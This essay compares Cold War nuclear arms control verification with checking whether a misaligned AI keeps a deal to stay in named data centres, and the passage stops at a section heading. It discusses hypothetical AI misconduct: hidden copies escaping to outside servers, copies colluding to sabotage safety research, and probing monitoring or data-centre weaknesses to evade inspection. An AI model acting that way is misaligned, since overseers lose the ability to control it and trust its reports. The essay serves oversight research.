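# Arms control verification as a model for checking a misaligned AI's compliance

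## An agreement whose other party is an AI

Arms control verification is how a state checks whether another state is keeping an agreement to limit weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union developed most of its methods between the late 1950s and 1991, when neither had much reason to trust the other. At first each side watched from outside, with satellites, radar and listening posts. From the late 1980s they also exchanged lists of missiles and sent inspectors to each other's bases to check the lists. The record is fairly good. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) covers three families of nuclear treaty and finds no known major failure in the strongest verification system widely used in each. It also finds only a few known attempts at serious cheating that could have tested those systems, and weaker earlier systems missed some cheating.

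Some AI safety researchers now expect that people may one day want to make an agreement with an AI system. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. The default response, according to *Agenda*, an essay on trading with such systems, is to detect it, contain it and shut it down. But developers might discover one that they cannot confidently shut down, or one whose cooperation is worth trading for. They would then need to know whether it was keeping its word, and the nuclear powers have more practice than anyone at checking an adversary's promises. Whether that practice would work on an AI is disputed. Some expect it to carry over with modest changes, others think no inspector can check a much cleverer party, and a third group would accept only promises that people can check whatever the AI intends.

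### The data-centre agreement

Suppose a company finds that one of its models is misaligned. Thousands of copies are running, and the company suspects a few have already reached machines it does not control. A model's weights are the numbers that make it up after training, and anyone who has them can copy, run or alter the model. A copy is either a running instance of those weights or a stored file from which someone could start one. The other party to any agreement (the AI counterparty, from here on) has to be the system with all its copies, because a promise from one copy is worth little if the others ignore it.

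The AI counterparty promises to run only in a dozen named data centres, to keep no undeclared copies, and to stop acquiring compute (the chips and running time used to train or operate AI models). In return, it gets a fixed share of running time for its own purposes and a fund that trustees pay out over the years while it complies.

The payment side of this borrows from *Making deals with early schemers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It describes a donation to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, with most of the money held in escrow until people can judge in hindsight whether the AI cooperated. The AI might spend the money on computing time to work out what it values, on a cause it favours, or on running more copies of itself. However, Redwood is considering a weaker AI, with less than about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the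 future. People could also inspect much of what they would buy from that AI on delivery, such as a demonstration of covert reasoning or a list of security holes. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes a similar trade, in which the AI points out where its own copies secretly colluded to sabotage safety research and receives resources later.

The data-centre agreement is harder because the AI mostly promises not to do things. Redwood concedes that an AI will struggle to make a credible promise not to attempt a takeover, and hopes that better tools will make it possible to check years later. A check that late may be enough for a weak AI, but it is much less useful to people who need to know this month whether there is a copy of the AI on a server in another country.

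The case also assumes an AI of moderate power. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that systems much weaker than people pose little risk, and that dramatically stronger systems would lose so little by fighting people that models of bargaining stop applying. An agreement makes sense only between those extremes, and it may stop making sense if the AI grows more powerful while the agreement is in force.

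Most of the literature on verification and AI concerns treaties in which governments limit what they and their companies may do with the technology. Baker's report is one example. Another is *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how governments could verify a ban on certain research inside the countries that sign it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides the job of a hardware treaty into stopping escape from the control regime, stopping uncontrolled acquisition of resources, and detecting hidden capacity. That division fits the data-centre agreement closely, but the party that might cheat is different. In these treaties the inspected party is a government, and AI is the thing under limits, as missiles were in arms control. In the data-centre agreement the inspected party is an AI. Unlike a missile, it could read the inspection rules and plan around them.

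Some differences favour the human inspectors. The dozen data centres on the list belong to people, who can enter without asking, count the chips and copy the logs, which is more than any American inspector could do at a Soviet base. Copies that are not on the list are harder to find. The Soviet Union mostly had to hide things on territory that it or its allies held, so the Americans knew where to point their satellites. An undeclared copy could sit on rented servers anywhere, under a human customer's name.

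### Monitoring and verification

Edward Ifft, a former State Department official, distinguishes monitoring from verification in *Witness for the Prosecution*, though people often use the words interchangeably. Monitoring is gathering data relevant to an obligation, while verification involves a judgement, at the political level, about whether a party is meeting that obligation. This distinction affects what inspectors may report. Under the bilateral nuclear treaties, an inspection team could record an "ambiguity" but never a "violation", partly to keep visits calm and partly because judging whether a violation had occurred might require information that nobody could see from one site on one day.

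*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, lists five components of a verification regime: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. The treaty language comes first because it defines what a monitor should look for. The 2002 Moscow Treaty between the United States and Russia capped deployed strategic warheads without an agreed definition of which warheads counted. Each side declared a number, and neither could confirm the other's. The data-centre agreement would fail in the same way if it left "copy" undefined. An AI might train a smaller model to imitate itself, or store half its weights in each of two places, and then argue that it had made no copy.

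Analysis is the sorting and comparing of what the monitors collect. Evaluation is the judgment of whether a party has complied, which Woolf describes as essentially political because the evidence nearly always leaves some doubt. Resolution is the response to a finding of noncompliance, ranging from a private complaint to abandoning the treaty. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, found that success in settling such complaints often depended more on political considerations than on technical ones.

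Judging compliance does not require proof beyond reasonable doubt. *SALT II*, an American paper on verifying the 1979 treaty of that name, rejected that standard and held that verification needs less precision than military intelligence, because it concerns only those features of the other side's forces that the treaty's provisions cover. However, Ifft warns that an international body may know enough to find a state in breach but still be unable to certify that a state is complying, because the relevant site may be one that nobody visited. An AI's promise that it has no undeclared copies poses the same problem, because a copy may be somewhere nobody has checked.

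### Nitze's standard

No monitoring system finds every violation, so governments needed a standard for how much detection was enough. In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset them. The Reagan administration thought this too lax. It argued that if the Soviet Union was seen to break small provisions at will, this would hurt the United States politically even where the Soviets gained no military advantage. It asked for "effective" verification instead, although Woolf observes that the two standards looked much the same in Senate testimony.

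Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser and negotiator under Reagan, gave the best-known definition of effective verification at hearings on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. He said that if the other side went beyond the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States would detect this in time to respond effectively and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". The physicist David Hafemeister, who later worked for the Senate committee concerned, quotes this definition in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. It sets four conditions, and a verification regime must meet all of them.

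The violation has to be significant. Nitze admitted that the Soviets could hide some missiles. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report of his testimony, he argued that a secret force large enough to matter would be costly and risky to keep, and would become less reliable every year because the Soviets could not test-fly it. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that William Colby, a former CIA director, told the same committee that the Soviets could hide a weapon or several, but not "an effective military force". Later experience supported this distinction. A presidential report of 1993 listed six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty, including two missiles that inspectors found at a base after the Soviets should have removed them, and a ten-day refusal to let Americans x-ray missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister judged all six militarily insignificant compared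 with the 1,846 missiles that the Soviets destroyed.

An AI undermines this reasoning, because a hidden copy does not decay in storage and, unlike Colby's single weapon, can become thousands. But weights do nothing without chips to run on, so a sensible threshold for the data-centre agreement would probably depend much more on how much compute the undeclared copies could access than on how many there were.

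The next condition, detection, requires only a good chance of catching the violation. Nitze claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence". Secretary of State James Baker broadened the condition at the 1992 hearings on START, the treaty on long-range weapons, saying that the regime should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. With an AI counterparty, such a pattern might include a string of missing log entries and a chip order slightly above the agreed limit. Each could be a clerical error, but together they might be the AI testing how closely it is being watched.

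Whether a breach is detected in time depends on how fast the violator can turn it into an advantage. A month's delay mattered little against a missile force that took years to build, but it could matter a great deal against software.

Once a violation is detected, there has to be a response that removes the benefit of cheating. Many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s doubted this step most. They expected Washington to detect Soviet cheating and do nothing because it lacked either the weapons or the will, and some concluded that the treaties were a bad bargain however good the monitoring was. In the data-centre agreement, the obvious response is to cut the power at the dozen sites, but that would stop the copies that stayed there as promised and leave the escaped ones running.

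### Objects and activities, never intentions

Woolf defines verification as deciding whether another country's "forces or activities" fall within the agreed bounds. Cold War inspectors did not try to learn whether Moscow meant to keep its promises. Ifft gives the example of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions but not preparations for them. Even clear evidence of apparent preparations is not a legitimate reason to request an inspection, since a state may lawfully stay ready to test in case it withdraws from the treaty. As a general legal principle, neither the intent nor the capability to violate a treaty is itself a violation. Any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry, for example, could make biological weapons.

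Part of the reason is practical, since satellites can photograph a silo but not a plan. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that established verification methods rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent yet. The closest candidate is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate a model's internal workings into concepts people understand, but it does not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

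Governments stopped verifying when they felt sure of each other's intentions. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, told the Senate in 2002 that the Moscow Treaty needed no detailed verification measures because neither side had an interest in evading it. Verification was for cases where nobody could say that, and a misaligned AI is plainly such a case. The data-centre agreement assumes that the AI would rather not be bound by it. Its terms cover copies, places and chips because people might be able to find those.

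A drawback of this restraint is that an AI could spend a year mapping the weaknesses of its data centres without breaking the agreement, as long as it used none of them. People could add a ban on such preparations, but they would then be trying to check the AI's reasoning, and arms control has no method for that.

### What the two sides had in common

The Cold War methods also relied on likenesses between the parties that nobody had to write into a treaty.

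- Their scientists were comparable. In 1987 the American agencies split three to three on whether Soviet underground tests had probably exceeded an agreed size limit. The answer turned on how to correct seismic readings for the different rock under the Nevada and Semipalatinsk test sites, and Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. Measurements at Semipalatinsk itself in 1988 helped to show that the American correction was too small, and the first President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. A physical measurement could end the quarrel because the Americans understood the physics as well as the Soviets did. If the inspected party is the better scientist, the inspectors cannot be sure that it has no way of fooling the instrument.

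- Inspection went both ways. The INF Treaty put American inspectors on Soviet soil and Soviet inspectors on American soil, as the Carnegie Endowment (2007) recalled on its twentieth anniversary, so each side knew from its own bases what a visit could reveal. The AI counterparty would want to check that the fund exists and that the trustees are honest, and it would have to do so largely through information that people supply. Redwood notes that developers' attempts to teach AIs false facts could harm their credibility here.

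- They worked at similar speeds. Both sides were governments, with staffs who had to meet, write orders and move heavy equipment. Goldstein expects AI systems to decide on a different time scale, perhaps in nanoseconds, and to gain abilities in sudden jumps.

- Their secrets depended on people who could defect. Baker lists human sources among the monitoring methods that reach beyond declared sites, and a hidden missile programme needs a great many workers, any of whom may have a grievance or a price. Copies of one model share the same weights and may well share the same goals; Goldstein mentions a swarm of identical agents acting in concert as one form the adversary could take. The deals that Redwood proposes would in effect recruit informers among them, for instance by paying an AI to reveal the signals its copies use to collude. Whether a copy would sell out the rest is unknown.

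- Each could answer in kind. A side that caught the other cheating could build the same weapon, and each had cities and civilians to lose. Goldstein argues that tit for tat requires this sort of symmetry, and that an AI may have no civilians, cities or territory to put at risk. He suggests creating some, by granting AIs a physical territory or by adopting the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of published "price lists", which here would match each human city to a compute cluster. The dozen data centres would be a small step in that direction, provided the AI counterparty valued what it had there more than what it could get by leaving.

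## How rival states checked each other's weapons

The 1972 agreements did not require the two sides to exchange lists of their weapons or admit inspectors. The INF Treaty of 1987 required both for intermediate-range missiles, and START I (1991) and New START (2010) extended them to the long-range missiles that each side cared about most. Baker sees this pattern in all the strongest nuclear verification systems, each of which followed a weaker one that had lowered the political and legal barriers to it.

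*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) distinguishes arms control verification from the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that a country's civil nuclear programme is not used to make weapons. People who draw on this history often treat the two as the same. The data-centre agreement resembles arms control because it has two parties and agreed limits, but the search for undeclared copies is more like the IAEA's work.

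### Satellites and listening posts

National technical means are remote sensors that a state operates without the other side's help, including photographic satellites, radar, and receivers that pick up radio signals. The term is vague because the American and Soviet governments preferred not to say exactly what it covered. The United States did not officially admit until 1978 that it photographed the Soviet Union from orbit.

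In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the two SALT I agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. In both, each side agreed to check compliance using its own technical means, not to interfere with the other's, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded the checking. Neither side had to change its existing construction or overhaul practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could keep doing so.

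These promises were open to dispute. In the 1970s Soviet delegates complained about shelters that American crews had put over Minuteman missile silos during construction work. The Americans replied that the shelters protected the work from the weather, and eventually made them smaller.

The negotiators also made verification easier by limiting things that satellites could count. The interim agreement covered launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes. A silo takes a long time to dig and cannot move. Satellites could not count the missiles in a warehouse or the warheads under a nose cone, so SALT I left both unlimited. SALT II, which the two sides signed in 1979 but never brought into force, dealt with warheads indirectly. If a side had ever tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every launcher for that type counted as carrying them.

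SALT I limited launchers, which were easy to check, but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both sides added thousands of warheads in the 1970s without breaking SALT I. An agreement with an AI could fail in the same way if it limited only what is easy to count.

Missile tests gave the listening posts some of their best evidence. A missile in flight radios measurements to its designers, such as its acceleration, its fuel use and when it releases each warhead. Engineers call this stream telemetry, and anyone with a receiver in range can record it. American analysts used Soviet telemetry to estimate how much a new missile could lift and how many warheads it could carry. In the 1970s Soviet engineers began to encrypt more of it.

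SALT II allowed each side to encrypt its missile-test data except where encryption impeded verification. To apply that rule, the two sides had to settle which data verification required, and neither could do so without revealing secrets. Moscow asked Washington which data it was missing. Washington declined to say, because the answer would have shown what its receivers could pick up. In 1984 the Reagan administration declared the Soviet encryption a violation.

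START I ended the argument over which telemetry was needed for verification. Both sides had to broadcast their telemetry unencrypted, with limited exceptions, and hand over recordings. This made compliance much simpler to judge, because analysts only had to check whether they could read the signal. New START required less telemetry sharing because it did not limit new types of missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side shared recordings and other data on up to five tests a year.

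By the 1980s the Soviet Union was also putting missiles on trucks, which could drive into garages between satellite passes. The INF Treaty therefore required the Soviets to cooperate with satellite monitoring. Up to six times a year, American officials could ask them to open the garage roofs at a base for mobile long-range missiles and bring the launchers into the open. The Soviets had six hours to comply, and then had to leave everything in view long enough for a satellite to pass over.

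### Lists, labels and notices

The 1972 interim agreement froze land-based launchers without stating how many there were, and American officials worked from their own count of Soviet silos. Moscow formally supplied figures for its long-range forces for the first time in SALT II. The INF Treaty went much further, with a memorandum that gave the numbers, types and locations of the missiles and launchers the treaty would abolish. New START's three-part data exchange was the fullest for long-range weapons still in service.

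The New START database held the numbers, types and locations of everything the treaty limited. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017), the two sides first exchanged data within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force and updated the database every six months. The database was accompanied by site diagrams, which the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* required the host to draw to scale, with a reference point, the boundaries of the inspection site, and every road and rail exit. The boundaries determined in advance which buildings an inspector could enter and which exits the host had to close to missiles during a visit.

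Every long-range missile and heavy bomber also carried a unique identifier, in effect a serial number, which the host applied with its own technology and was never allowed to change. For a missile in a launch canister, the number appeared on the first stage and the canister, and also on or near the launcher if the missile was in one. Inspectors had the right to read these numbers. Even though the host made the labels itself, inspectors could catch it cheating if they saw two missiles with the same number. A missile with no number, or with one missing from the database, would be a violation wherever it was found.

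Notifications kept the database current between updates. Russia had to tell the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left the plant at Votkinsk, and again when it arrived at its destination. In a 2011 example from the Arms Control Association, a side sent a notice when one of its heavy bombers had been outside its home country for more than 24 hours.

Each of these instruments made the others more useful. When a notice came from Votkinsk, American analysts knew when to point a satellite at the plant and where to look for the missile afterwards. Inspectors could later read the missile's number at the base where Russia said it was. A Senate committee, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, expected the United States to gain a "reasonable understanding" of where each Russian missile and bomber was based and, over time, to learn their deployment and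 maintenance routines. A departure from routine could then be a reason to look more closely.

### Inspectors at the bases and the gates

The INF Treaty brought the first large inspection programme, with inspections for each stage of scrapping a missile force. In baseline inspections in the summer of 1988, each side checked the other's opening declaration against what was at the listed sites. In elimination inspections, inspectors watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles. By mid-1991 the Americans had destroyed 846 missiles, and the Soviets had destroyed more. Close-out inspections confirmed that a site had stopped its former work. Short-notice inspections let each side return to listed and former sites to check that nothing had come back.

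START I had to monitor a force that both sides would keep, repair and replace, so it needed more types of inspection. The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists inspections to check baseline data, data updates, new facilities, suspect sites, conversions and eliminations. Another type took place after dispersed mobile missiles returned to their bases.

| Agreement | In force | Short-notice visits allowed to each side per year | Permanent monitors at a missile plant |
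|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | None | None |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | 20 at first, then 15, then 10; none after 2001 | Yes, until 2001 |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 28 | Yes |
| Moscow Treaty | 2003–2011 | None | None |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 18 | None |

Inspectors lost less access under New START than its smaller inspection quota suggests. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that a single visit to an operating base did work that START I had split between two types of inspection. Russia also had far fewer sites left to visit.

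The INF Treaty's other novelty was permanent inspectors at factory gates. From 1988, up to 30 Americans lived beside the Votkinsk plant, west of the Urals, where Soviet workers assembled missiles. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. This arrangement, known as portal monitoring, relies on a factory having only a few exits. The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol* sets out the rules for START I's version. Monitors could confirm the number and type of missiles the plant declared as leaving, and that no others left. They could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile or one of its stages.

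Monitors at a factory's gate could count the missiles that came out, but could learn nothing about a factory the other side had not declared. The Americans left Votkinsk when START I expired in December 2009. New START relied instead on the 48-hour notice, the identifiers and the satellites. This was cheaper but gave the Americans less direct evidence, because they now depended on Russia to announce each missile.

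### Telling the SS-20 from the SS-25

Inspectors at the Votkinsk gate also had to deal with a banned missile that they could not tell from a legal one by looking. The SS-20, the main target of the INF Treaty, carried three warheads and travelled in a sealed canister on a heavy truck. The SS-25, a long-range missile with one warhead, was not covered by the treaty. Like the SS-20, it came out of Votkinsk and travelled in a canister on a truck, and one of its stages looked very similar to an SS-20 stage. Soviet units with the SS-25 were also moving into bases that SS-20 units had left, so an American who found canisters at such a base could not tell by looking whether the Soviets were obeying the ban. Opening every canister would have shown the Americans far more about a missile still in service than the Soviets would accept.

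The two sides settled on measuring neutrons, which the plutonium in a warhead gives off all the time and which pass through the wall of a canister. Three warheads produce a different pattern of neutrons along the outside of the canister than one warhead does. In 1989 the two sides took reference readings on both types of missile and agreed on the detector and where to put it. After that, an inspector at a former SS-20 base could have a closed canister measured and compare the reading with the reference. At the Votkinsk gate, the Americans used an x-ray machine that imaged only an agreed part of the missile.

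Before this, the Americans had only a Soviet officer's word for what was inside. The method worked partly because inspectors only had to choose between two known missiles, with a reference for each, and did not need to learn how either warhead worked. Cheating was also hard. To make an SS-20 give the same reading as an SS-25, the Soviets would have had to remove warheads, which would have defeated much of the purpose of keeping the missile, or add shielding that inspectors might notice. An AI's inspectors would similarly need a signal that the AI could not change without giving up most of what it stood to gain by cheating.

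Similar detectors stayed in use under New START, whose equipment list includes two neutron detectors for each American team that Sandia National Laboratories, a weapons laboratory, custom-built.

### One warhead inspection, step by step

Under START I, the sides agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile and multiplied it by the number of missiles to get the total that counted toward the limit. New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and used the actual number on each missile, so inspectors needed a way to check that number. Each year, each side could carry out ten "Type One" inspections at bases with deployed weapons and eight "Type Two" inspections at places that held only non-deployed ones. An American Type One inspection of a Russian base with missiles in silos went roughly as follows.

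Russia made its declaration long before the visit. The database listed the base, and the site diagram showed each silo's designation and location.

The American team wore civilian clothes and flew in on a type of aircraft Russia had agreed to. At least two members had to speak Russian. Russian escorts examined the equipment and could impound anything they thought had another use. Most of it was simple. The annex lists measuring tapes, adhesive tape, two pocket calculators, magnetic compasses, ten flashlights and a hundred tamper-proof seals.

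When the team landed, the Russians still did not know where it wanted to go. The team leader had four hours to name the base and the type of inspection, and Russia then had 24 hours to get the team there. Once the base was named, missiles, launchers and anything large enough to hide them had to stay inside the inspection site until the inspectors had finished.

At the base, the Russians gave the inspectors a list of the deployed missiles and the number of warheads on each. The inspection team's leader then picked one missile. Rose Gottemoeller, the American official in charge of treaty verification, told a conference in 2011 that inspectors could confirm the actual number of warheads on any randomly selected missile.

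The team then had to confirm that it was at the right silo. Russia supplied the satellite-navigation receivers, so the rules required checks in case someone had tampered with them. Inspectors first tested two receivers at two points with known coordinates, one chosen by the escorts and one by the inspectors. Each reading had to be within 12 seconds of the known latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres north to south. Inspectors then sealed the receivers in a container and checked the seal at the silo before anyone switched a receiver on.

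Inspectors then counted the warheads by counting re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. Each cone can hold only one warhead. Russian crews could cover the cones to hide their shape, as long as inspectors could still count them.

If the Russians said an object on the front of the missile was not a warhead, they had the right to prove it with a neutron detector. The rules for the detector were stricter than for anything else. If it was American, Russia had already received one of the same model and had 30 days to examine it and decide whether to allow it. Russian specialists could also partly take apart the detectors that the Americans brought to the airport. Between visits, the detectors stayed there in tamper-proof containers. Before using a detector, the team took two readings of the natural background, and the detector passed if the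 two differed by no more than 30 percent of their average. Otherwise, the team took a third reading, and the detector could still pass if that reading was within 30 percent of the closer of the first two.

Finally, the inspectors compared their count with the number Russia had declared for that missile. If something did not match, they could ask for a photograph. An escort took it on a Russian camera, with a measuring stick in the frame, and both sides signed the print. Neither side could stop the visit over a broken seal or a faulty receiver. The rule in most such cases was to record the problem in the inspection report and carry on, and the two governments argued about it later in a joint commission.

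### Why a false declaration was risky

Russia had to declare the number of warheads on every missile at a base before it knew which missile the Americans would inspect. It learned which base they had chosen about a day before the inspectors arrived, and which missile only once they were there. If it had declared one warhead on each missile but loaded four on some, removing the extra warheads at that point would have meant opening a silo and bringing up special vehicles, with inspectors on the base and perhaps a satellite overhead.

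The American inspectors did not need to open every silo, because Russia could not arrange for them to see only the missiles it had declared honestly. One visit might easily miss a small number of falsely declared missiles, and the odds of catching one depended on how many there were. But the Americans could return ten times a year, to whichever base looked suspicious, and Russia would have had to hide its cheating every time.

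A single mismatch between a declared figure and an inspection would also have been unusually good evidence. When the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking SALT II, it relied on its own intelligence, much of which it could not show anyone. Under New START, it could have pointed to Russia's own figure and to a report that inspectors and escorts had made on the spot. Edward Warner, who represented the American defence secretary at the negotiations, thought this would discourage cheating because each side would know that the other had "a significant capability to uncover discrepancies", as he told senators in testimony reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

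A lie about one item also tended to require other lies. To keep an extra missile at a declared base, Russia would have needed to send no notice when the missile left Votkinsk, leave it out of the database, and give it either no identifier or a copied one. Even then, any two conflicting facts from the satellites, the inspectors or the earlier notices could have exposed the deception.

A state could instead keep the missile somewhere off the list, where random selection did not help inspectors find it. Verification specialists call a declaration correct if what it contains is true, and complete if nothing is missing from it. Inspectors who draw their sample from the declaration test whether it is correct. To check whether it was complete, states relied mostly on satellites, other intelligence and the labels. For the data-centre agreement, this means people could test the AI's account of the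 dozen sites by choosing which machines to examine after the AI had committed to that account, but they would need another method to find a server that was never on the list.

New START also left some things out on purpose. It did not track warheads removed from launchers, so either side could keep spares in storage. It counted a bomber as one warhead, even if the bomber could carry 16 to 20. Non-deployed missiles had labels and fixed storage places, but the treaty did not limit their number. The negotiators relied on a cap of 800 launchers, deployed or not, to stop either side from quickly turning its spares into a larger force.

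### The record up to the end of 2026

While New START inspections ran, the United States and Russia seem to have used almost every visit they were allowed. According to the State Department's 2012 *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, each side carried out all 18 of its permitted inspections in 2011, and by then the two had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications. In October 2012, partway through the treaty's second year, the State Department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* showed 14 American inspections and 12 Russian ones. By early 2023 the State Department had counted 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications. The maximum of 36 inspections a year comes to 324 over the nine years that inspections ran.

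All 328 New START inspections took place before April 2020. The Covid-19 pandemic stopped them, and they never resumed. In August 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia blocked American inspections, and in November it postponed a joint commission meeting that would have discussed the matter, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation for refusing inspections. Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023) reported that this was the first such accusation under New START.

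Vladimir Putin announced a suspension of the treaty the next month. From 28 February 2023 Russia stopped sending notifications and data as well. The United States responded that June by withholding its own notifications and refusing to receive Russian inspectors. The State Department (2023) explained that most notifications existed to help each side verify the other's compliance, "especially in combination with on-site inspections", so they were less useful without them. The United States kept sending notices of missile launches, which are covered by a separate 1988 agreement.

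In its report on 2024, the State Department (2025) could not certify that Russia was complying with the treaty, and it listed the missing inspections, notifications and data updates among Russia's violations. Satellites still flew, but American inspectors could no longer check missiles in person against a list, and the United States no longer had a current list.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to its main limits for one more year, but the United States had not replied. The treaty's ban on interfering with satellites and concealing missiles from them lapsed with it. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that the two countries have relied largely on their own intelligence since the inspections stopped. They are back to roughly the methods of 1972, with much better satellites but without the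 similar bans that SALT I contained.

Talks on a replacement had not begun by late November 2026. On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, found no deadline or format for it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) found no mention of arms reduction talks in the summit declaration. China has consistently refused to join three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller.

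Verification as thorough as New START's was always uncommon. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in the database of the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. About fifty of them, nearly 40 percent, have no oversight, not even a procedure for raising a complaint. The paper counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

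Tefera and colleagues produced this work at a two-day research event, and their categories are loose. They place the SALT agreements in the era of independent inspection, although SALT had no inspectors. They also give an agreement from 1817 the same weight as New START. Still, the 40 percent figure concerns agreements with no verification mechanism, which should be the easiest category to classify correctly.

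*Trust but Quantify*, a companion piece from the same event by Miars, Riley and colleagues, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. The score combines factors such as depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The researchers chose their own weights, which users can change in an online tool, so small differences in score mean little. The researchers attribute the high scores of the American and Soviet treaties mainly to politics, and less to the danger of the weapons. The two governments had equal reason to want rigorous checks, and each could demand them from the other.

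## The case for using the same methods on an AI

American inspectors could check Soviet compliance without trusting the Soviet Union or knowing what its leaders intended, because they could count something scarce. Missiles were countable because each one needed a special factory, a silo or heavy truck, and an entry in an inventory. People who expect the same methods to work on an AI think compute is also scarce and countable. An AI can store its weights almost anywhere, but a stored copy does nothing until it runs on chips, and only a few companies make chips that run the largest models well. Baker points out that the supply of those chips is much more concentrated than the supply of uranium. An inspector who could account for the chips would know roughly how many undeclared copies could be running, whatever the AI wanted.

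The people who worked out the details of verification were mostly writing about treaties between governments. They did not go on to claim that the same checks would make an AI keep its agreements.

### Proposals written for governments

Baker limited his 2023 argument to training models on thousands of specialised chips, because hardware is easier to track than algorithms or data. He imagined chips with built-in checks, such as an activity log that nobody could alter without leaving traces. For each objection that had slowed nuclear inspections, he asked whether some nuclear verification system had succeeded despite a difficulty at least as bad. Governments would dislike revealing where their data centres are, but Washington and Moscow told each other where their missile bases were. Inspections would cost money and interrupt work, though he roughly estimated that they would cost about as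 much as the IAEA's, or less. Officials would lack legal powers and precedents, but the nuclear powers had built theirs up treaty by treaty.

Baker concluded that two preparations would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to levels that nuclear arms control had managed. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways of checking chips without exposing their owners' secrets. Governments would have to set up a first, incomplete system with enough legal flexibility to close its gaps later. This argument is stronger on politics and money than on the technical question. An AI's inspectors would have to work out what a computer was doing, and Baker notes that nuclear arms control offers no example to follow because its inspectors never had to do this.

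*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compared five security agreements on technologies with both civil and military uses. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can send inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the work. Wasil and colleagues inferred that any AI agreement would probably need effective verification as its foundation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors would check that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules, and that there are no large undeclared uses, either on chips they know about or in data centres they do not. The first task tests whether a declaration is correct and the second whether it is complete,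 which is again harder to test.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. The treaty would ban any training run that takes more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. Governments would find the existing chips, gather them into monitored sites, track new ones from the factory and check what each site was computing. Scher and colleagues think this would work if governments adopted it now, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it.

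Their limits apply to training, but the AI counterparty has already been trained, and running one copy of it takes a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it. A copy might need only a server or two, which would be much easier to hide than thousands of chips.

In September 2026 Panda and James McKeon advised researchers on AI verification to prepare for political as well as technical problems. They wrote that technology limited nuclear inspectors, but that the main obstacles were political, both at home and abroad. They also warned against planning for the worst case, and named a rogue superintelligence among the fears that now drive such planning. That warning is hard to apply to an agreement with a misaligned AI, which starts fairly close to the worst case. Their point about politics applies more easily, because an outside inspector would need the company's permission to inspect the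 dozen data centres in the example, though not a foreign government's.

### Satellites, power data and chip records

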